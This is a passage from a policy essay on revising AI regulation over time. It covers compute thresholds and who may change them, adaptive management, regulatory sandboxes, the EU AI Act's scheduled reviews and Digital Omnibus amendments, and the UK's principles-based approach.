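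The disclosure also affects the American debate. On 30 November David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to a proposed US threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* put the threshold at about one-hundredth of the compute of leading models. The worry about costs for small developers is reasonable, but most of the 2026 Claude models are less than ten times above the threshold.

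Bad estimates would have distorted a frontier-relative threshold even more, because setting one requires knowing the size of the largest training run. Companies could also manipulate it. If the threshold were one-tenth of the largest run, a developer that announced a run of 10^28 FLOP would raise it to 10^27 and exempt most of its rivals, along with its own smaller models. A drafter who wants such a threshold should first require developers to report their largest runs to the regulator in confidence.

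### Who may change the number

The main laws and proposals give the power to change the threshold to quite different bodies.

| Measure | Threshold | Who could change it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The Commerce Department | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
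| AI Act (EU, 2024) | 10^25 | The Commission, by delegated act | The official text still has 10^25 |
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | 10^26, and a training cost above $100 million | A state agency, from 2027 | Governor Newsom vetoed the bill |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | 10^26 | The legislature | The first recommendations are due by January 2027 |

SB 1047 would have had California's Government Operations Agency update the compute threshold every year. However, the agency could not have changed the $100 million minimum training cost, so it could not have extended the law to a dangerous model that cost less to train. An early version of SB 53 let the Attorney General update its definitions. The final act instead has a review clause, under which the Department of Technology recommends updates to a few definitions every year and the legislature can ignore the recommendations.

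The European procedure is more flexible. Under the European Commission's *Article 97*, the Commission consults national experts before it adopts a delegated act. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission's power to adopt these acts began in August 2024 and lasts five years. It renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it at any time. A delegated act adopted in early December 2026 could therefore apply by March 2027, or by June with the extension. The compute used in the largest training runs would roughly double in six months, which is tolerable when the debate is over factors of ten.

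The Commission has been slow to use this power. France and Germany were already pressing for a higher threshold in July 2025, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal Commission note of early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, the Commission still had not committed to an update (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The threshold is 10^25 in the official text of *Article 51* (European Commission), which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, and the Commission's website still showed that figure in late November. The Commission's expert panel on the act met on 23 November, but *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular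 meeting* (European Commission) does not mention the threshold among the topics.

None of these four numbers appears to have changed. This is weak evidence that updating fails, since only the EU's has been in force long enough for anyone to expect a revision. Officials have changed less important numbers before they became final. The Commission's draft guidelines of April 2025 used 10^22 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and the final version three months later used 10^23. The guidelines are not binding, and neither Parliament nor the Council had to consider them. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed raising the network speed at which a computing cluster became reportable under the executive order, but it never finished the rule.

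### Fixed reviews or continuous assessment

Erben and colleagues compare three ways to update a compute threshold: an automatic formula, reviews on fixed dates, and continuous assessment by an expert body. An automatic formula, such as one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, needs no new decision but misses gains in algorithmic efficiency. Fixed reviews leave time for consultation and give developers some warning. But developers can time their training runs around a known date, and even a yearly review may be too slow. A permanent expert body can respond sooner and builds up knowledge that an occasional committee lacks. But it needs more staff and may surprise a developer with new duties in the middle of training.

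They tentatively favour continuous assessment, although their summary also suggests reviews twice a year. Doing both seems better than continuous assessment alone. The Commission already has a permanent AI Office and may amend the threshold whenever it finds this "necessary", but it has no deadline for deciding and has not used the power in more than two years. A fixed review date would at least make it explain why it was keeping the threshold unchanged.

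If reviews happen every six months, the regulator has to set each threshold high enough to allow for the compute used in the largest training runs to double before the next review. Since training takes two to six months, Erben and colleagues also suggest publishing the expected range of future thresholds, so that developers can tell before they start training whether a model is likely to be covered.

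### May an agency decide whom a law covers?

Moving a threshold changes who has to obey the law, so critics can fairly object that elected legislators should make that decision. The objection has some basis in EU law. The treaties let the legislature delegate only "non-essential" elements of an act, and in a 2012 case about surveillance of sea borders, the Court of Justice held that political choices must stay with the legislature.

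The best reply is that the AI Act itself defines the category of models with high-impact capabilities, and the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model belongs in it. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it. Changing the threshold therefore mostly changes whether the developer or the Commission has to make the case. This reply is convincing for a tenfold increase but would be less so for a hundredfold cut, which could impose duties on many companies the legislature never had in mind.

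US law is currently more permissive. Congress may delegate a decision if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, a test the Supreme Court kept in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). In the closest precedent, *Gundy v. United States* (2019), the Court upheld a law that let the Attorney General decide whether its registration requirements for sex offenders applied to people convicted before it passed. But only four justices joined the main opinion, and a fifth, who agreed with the result, was willing to reconsider the test in a later case.

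In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, but it accepted that Congress may expressly authorise an agency to define a term. A drafter should therefore expressly give the agency the power to change the threshold. Executive Order 14110's reporting duty was more exposed to challenge than a duty under such a statute would be, because it relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which does not mention AI models.

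Carey argues that the concept of "systemic risk" builds uncertainty into the AI Act itself. The act's definitions support this, because systemic risk concerns large-scale harm but is tied to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model could therefore stop meeting the definition when competitors overtake it, even though it is no less harmful. Neither the Commission nor a developer can work out the right compute threshold from such a concept. The broad term does let the law cover harms that its drafters did not foresee, and a clear threshold lets developers know what to expect in the meantime. But the Commission still has to decide what it is trying to measure each time it reviews the threshold.

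A US statute could answer most of these objections by stating a purpose, a range and a deadline:

> (1) A covered model is a model that a developer trains with more than 10^26 FLOP.
>
> (2) The Secretary may by rule replace that figure with another between 10^25 and 10^27, so that subsection (1) covers the most capable models then available.
>
> (3) By 30 June each year the Secretary shall either propose a new figure or publish reasons for keeping the old one.
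>
> (4) A new figure takes effect six months after the Secretary publishes the final rule.

The range is the hardest part to choose. If the Secretary raised the threshold in step with 4.5-fold growth, it would reach the upper limit in about 18 months, and Congress would have to act again. A wider range would last longer but would leave more of the decision about coverage to the Secretary.

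## Testing and revising the rules once they apply

A regulator can revise a compute threshold by choosing a new number. Learning whether a testing or audit duty works takes longer, and the regulator has to plan for it before the duty starts. Environmental agencies have long planned this way, using a method called adaptive management. The method comes from a 1978 book by the ecologist C. S. Holling and colleagues, who thought a single prediction of environmental impact was a poor basis for managing ecosystems that keep changing.

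### Adaptive management

In adaptive management, managers state what they expect a measure to achieve, carry it out, monitor the results and adjust. Some also decide in advance what will trigger an adjustment. *Adaptive Management in the Courts* (Ruhl and Fischman, 2010) cites a 2009 plan for salmon in the Columbia River basin, under which a significant fall in fish numbers would trigger further protective measures. In the most ambitious versions, managers test different measures on separate plots and compare the results.

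An AI regulator could treat a duty to test models before release in the same way. It might predict that the tests will find four in five of the dangerous capabilities eventually discovered in those models. It would commit in advance to stricter tests if the share turned out lower, then collect reports for two years.

US agencies were quicker to adopt the term "adaptive management" than the method. Ruhl and Fischman call the usual result "a/m-lite", a version that almost always lacks a testable hypothesis and often lacks any procedure for learning. For example, a 2008 federal rule required developers who damaged wetlands to include an adaptive management plan in their proposals to compensate for the damage. But the rule left a local official to work out the response after something had gone wrong. Ruhl and Fischman attribute such weaknesses mainly to small budgets and political conflict.

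One review of 31 federal court decisions on the legality of adaptive management found that the government had lost more than half. This is weaker evidence against adaptive management than it seems, because some of the losses had other causes and the Forest Service won only 57.6% of its land-management cases in general. Judges mostly approved of the idea, but the vaguest plans were the most likely to fail, and agencies could not substitute a promise to adjust later for proof that a plan already met the legal standard. Similarly, if an AI statute required an agency to find a model safe before release, the agency could not approve the model merely by promising to monitor it.

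Under US administrative law, an agency is expected to gather evidence, hear the public and then make one final decision that a court can review. In *Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management*, Craig and Ruhl (2014) argue that this law must change to accommodate repeated adjustment. In *Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies*, Fischman and Ruhl still found a mismatch between flexibility and the law's aims of transparency, public participation and finality. A drafter can reduce this mismatch by writing the cycle of adjustment into the statute, including which adjustments need a new public consultation.

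### How rare planned revision is

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for US programmes that both committed to reconsidering a rule and gathered new evidence to inform the review. Only five of the 32 reported initiatives did both. They covered air-quality standards, aviation safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition.

More than half of the 32 programmes failed a basic check of whether agencies had carried them out and made substantive changes to rules. Six were promises of regular reviews that McCray and colleagues could not confirm had taken place. Other agencies changed rules without seeking new evidence, or gathered evidence without changing rules. The federal road-safety agency published a series of studies on its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used them to adjust a rule. The survey was informal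 and may have missed some programmes, but planned revision would be common only if it had missed a great many.

The air-quality programme shows how a well-funded review can refine a rule. Congress paid for a ten-year research effort on airborne particles, timed to inform the scheduled reviews. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had at first regulated all suspended particles together. As evidence grew that smaller particles did more harm, it moved to those under 10 micrometres and later to those under 2.5. But the EPA often missed its five-year deadlines, and several reviews began only after someone sued. A review deadline in an AI law is therefore more effective if outsiders can ask a court to enforce it.

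All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide whether to change the rule. For example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates every US civil aviation accident, but the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors on DC-10 aircraft failed in flight and critics alleged that officials had resisted the board's recommendations. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models but does not regulate them, could have a similar role for AI if a regulator had to respond to its findings.

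### Do AI regulators have what the method needs?

The US Interior Department's 2007 policy gives six conditions for using adaptive management. The decision must be consequential, managers must have an opportunity to apply what they learn, the objectives must be clear, and reducing uncertainty must be valuable. It must also be possible to express the uncertainty as competing, testable models and to set up an experiment and monitoring likely to reduce it.

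AI regulation meets some of these conditions. The decisions matter, better information would be valuable, and developers release models so often that a regulator gets many chances to apply a lesson. The dispute over what the EU's compute threshold should track shows that clear objectives are scarcer. Monitoring is also behind schedule. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), in July 2026 the Commission had still not published its final guidance on reporting serious AI incidents, almost a year after it was due.

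How a regulator can test a rule depends on the risk. It can compare how often a recruitment tool rejects women before and after a new duty applies. To judge a rule against catastrophic misuse, it would have to study near misses, as aviation investigators do, because it cannot wait for catastrophes to happen. Adaptive management also assumes that managers can correct their mistakes. Fishery managers can usually change a quota the following year, but a developer that has published a model's parameters cannot recall the copies. Adaptive management therefore suits rules for everyday uses of AI better than the decision to allow such a release.

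### Sandboxes

The EU's AI Act requires each member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, either its own or one shared with other states. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments from the European Parliament and Council, moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027, four months before the main duties for high-risk systems now begin. It also allows the Commission's AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox for some systems, with priority for smaller companies.

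The company and the authority first agree on a plan for developing and testing a system before it goes on the market. The company remains liable for damage to other people, but the authorities cannot fine it for breaking the act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. At the end, the company receives a report that it can use as evidence of compliance.

This arrangement mostly tests products against the rules. The authority may discover that a requirement is unclear or needlessly expensive, but it learns little about whether the requirement prevents harm, because every participant is trying to comply. Spain, which started early, selected 12 high-risk systems for a pilot in 2025 and used the experience to prepare compliance guides, which are useful to companies but don't show whether the duties are worth having.

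The SANDBOX Act, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for waivers of federal regulations that impede their products. Applicants would have to describe the risks and how they would reduce them. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times. If the responsible agency refused a waiver, the company could appeal to the office's director.

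Critics, including the consumer group Public Citizen, see this as deregulation that uses the public as test subjects. Supporters can reply that each waiver is temporary and that the office would report the results to Congress, which could then fix outdated rules for everyone. The critics have the better case on duration, because renewals would let a waiver run for ten years and few experiments need that long. A bill that allowed only one renewal, and only after an independent evaluator had published results, would be much easier to defend as an experiment.

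Ranchordás, who supports experimental legislation in principle, argued in 2021 that sandboxes are often badly designed experiments. Regulators choose participants that seem promising rather than selecting them at random, set no clear measure of success, and seldom have a comparison group. The results may therefore not apply to other companies. The criticism fits both the European and the American schemes. When a sandbox has more applicants than places, choosing randomly among the qualified ones would be an easy improvement.

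The best evidence on the results of sandboxes comes from finance. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, led by Giulio Cornelli, studied the sandbox that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened in 2016. They found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering, relative to firms that did not. This is good evidence that a sandbox helps its participants, though investors may partly have been responding to qualities that also impressed the regulator. The finding does not show whether customers were better off or whether the regulator wrote better rules. An evaluation of an AI sandbox should measure those outcomes too.

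### Scheduled review and the Digital Omnibus

Article 112 of the AI Act sets a timetable for reviews. Every year, the Commission must assess whether to change the list of prohibited practices or the list of high-risk uses in Annex III, which includes recruitment and border control. By 2 August 2028, it must evaluate the system of supervision and consider whether Annex III needs new areas. A year later, it must report on the whole act. It must then repeat both exercises every four years, and it proposes amendments if it thinks them necessary.

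Legislators amended the rules without waiting for this timetable. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and it came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied. The amendments therefore could not draw on experience of how those duties worked. They responded to delays in preparing technical standards, which give companies a practical way to show compliance, and in setting up many of the national authorities that would supervise those companies.

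The European Commission made no impact assessment for its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). In the explanatory memorandum, it describes the amendments as technical and says there were no policy options worth comparing. That is hard to accept, because Parliament and the Council soon chose a different option for the most important amendment, the new starting dates.

The annual review had little influence. On a strict reading of Article 112, the first was due by August 2025, but the Commission published it on 22 May 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission found no immediate need to change Annex III and considered it too early to judge the prohibitions. It did identify a possible gap for systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Omnibus bans such systems from 2 December 2026, but Parliament had already voted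 for a ban on "nudifier" apps in March, two months before the review appeared. Public alarm and a bill already open to amendment produced the ban faster than a scheduled review could have.

### Fixed dates or readiness

The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start only after it had decided that companies had the standards, guidelines or other support they needed to comply. PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline* (2026) reports that the duties for Annex III uses would have begun six months after that decision. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, would have begun after twelve months. If no decision came, the duties would have started on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

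Parliament and the Council dropped the trigger and kept those two final dates. Members of Parliament wanted "predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and adopted their position by 569 votes to 45 on 26 March 2026. Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the Council had also proposed fixed dates.

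Their reasoning was sound. If the start date had depended on the standards, a company planning a product for 2027 could not have known whether the duties would apply to it, and the timing would have been partly up to standards committees on which the affected companies sit. But with fixed dates, the duties cannot start early if the standards are ready early, and only another amendment can postpone them if the standards are late again.

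Postponing the duties can also leave more systems exempt indefinitely. Under the act's transitional rules, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 might therefore never have to comply, and neither might any further copy of the same version. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. A drafter who postpones a duty should consider setting a date when such exemptions end for all systems.

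The Omnibus left Article 112 unchanged, which shortens the period that each evaluation can cover.

| Evaluation due | Experience of Annex III duties, original dates | Experience of Annex III duties, new dates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2028 | 2 years | 8 months |
| 2 August 2029 | 3 years | 1 year 8 months |

The duties for AI in regulated products will begin on the day the first of these evaluations is due, which seems to be an oversight. Counting the evaluation deadline from the day the duties first apply would avoid this, as it would for the expiry date in a sunset clause.

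### Revision without statute

The UK tried to avoid such problems by not legislating. A March 2023 government white paper set out five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to contest decisions. Ministers planned to monitor this approach and adjust it. They expected to give regulators a legal duty to have regard to the principles if experience later showed a need for one. In February 2024 they asked several regulators to publish their plans for AI.

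The Conservatives lost office that July. The new Labour government promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill to impose them by the end of 2025. In October 2025 it proposed an "AI Growth Lab", a set of sandboxes in which companies could try products under temporarily relaxed rules.

Under such principles, the medical regulator can interpret fairness differently from the financial one, which is sensible when the harms differ. But nobody was required to make the planned revisions. The white paper came with no statutory deadline for a review, and the government that wrote it left office 16 months later. Existing regulators also have no general power over a developer whose model doesn't fall within any one field.

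International bodies recommend many of the same techniques. In 2021, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a recommendation on agile regulatory governance that encourages governments to evaluate rules throughout their life. Its 2024 framework for anticipatory governance adds systematic monitoring of emerging technologies. The World Economic Forum's 2020 toolkit for regulators covers experiments, as well as rules that specify outcomes instead of methods. These documents are useful lists of options, but a drafter still has to decide who must act on the evidence and by when.

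### Who benefits, who decides and who does the work

Continuous revision can favour companies that have the resources to take part every time. McCray and colleagues suggest that public-interest groups may avoid campaigning for planned revision because they would have to fight the same firms repeatedly. They also suspect that firms value stability enough to prefer a poor rule to a changing one, which would make companies less eager for revision than this objection assumes. Grouping changes into occasional scheduled reviews would reduce the burden on everyone with a small staff. Having an independent body assess the evidence would also reduce it, because companies could still lobby over the decision but would find it harder to dispute the facts. Permanent rules would not remove the advantage, because they can be reopened too, as the Omnibus reopened the AI Act outside any scheduled review.

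Another objection is that revision bypasses elected bodies. This does not apply to the Omnibus, which the European Parliament and the Council both passed, and it applies only partly to delegated acts, which either can block. The objection is much stronger against the British principles, because ministers can rewrite them without asking the UK Parliament. Requiring a vote on each revision would answer the objection but slow the process, though perhaps by less than advocates of delegation assume. The EU amended a major AI law in just over eight months, although an approaching deadline helped.

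The most serious difficulty is staffing. EU countries had to designate their supervisory authorities by August 2025. Almost a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum counted only five that had notified the Commission of their official contact points, and three more with provisional designations. The Commission estimated that the Omnibus would give its AI Office enough extra work for 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could transfer from elsewhere. The final text provides for "adequate resources" for the office but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget procedure. It also lets the office recover its costs from companies that break the rules, but that money will not pay for routine reviews.

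Regular reviews depend on secure funding. A scientific board reviewed US nutrition standards about every five years until its core funding ended in 1995. After that, reviews took place only when someone could assemble enough sponsors, and the 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium needed the support of nine government agencies. A legislature can guard against this by paying for the first evaluation of an AI law when it passes the law. If it cannot afford a serious review every year, one every three years would be better than an annual report that nobody has time to research.
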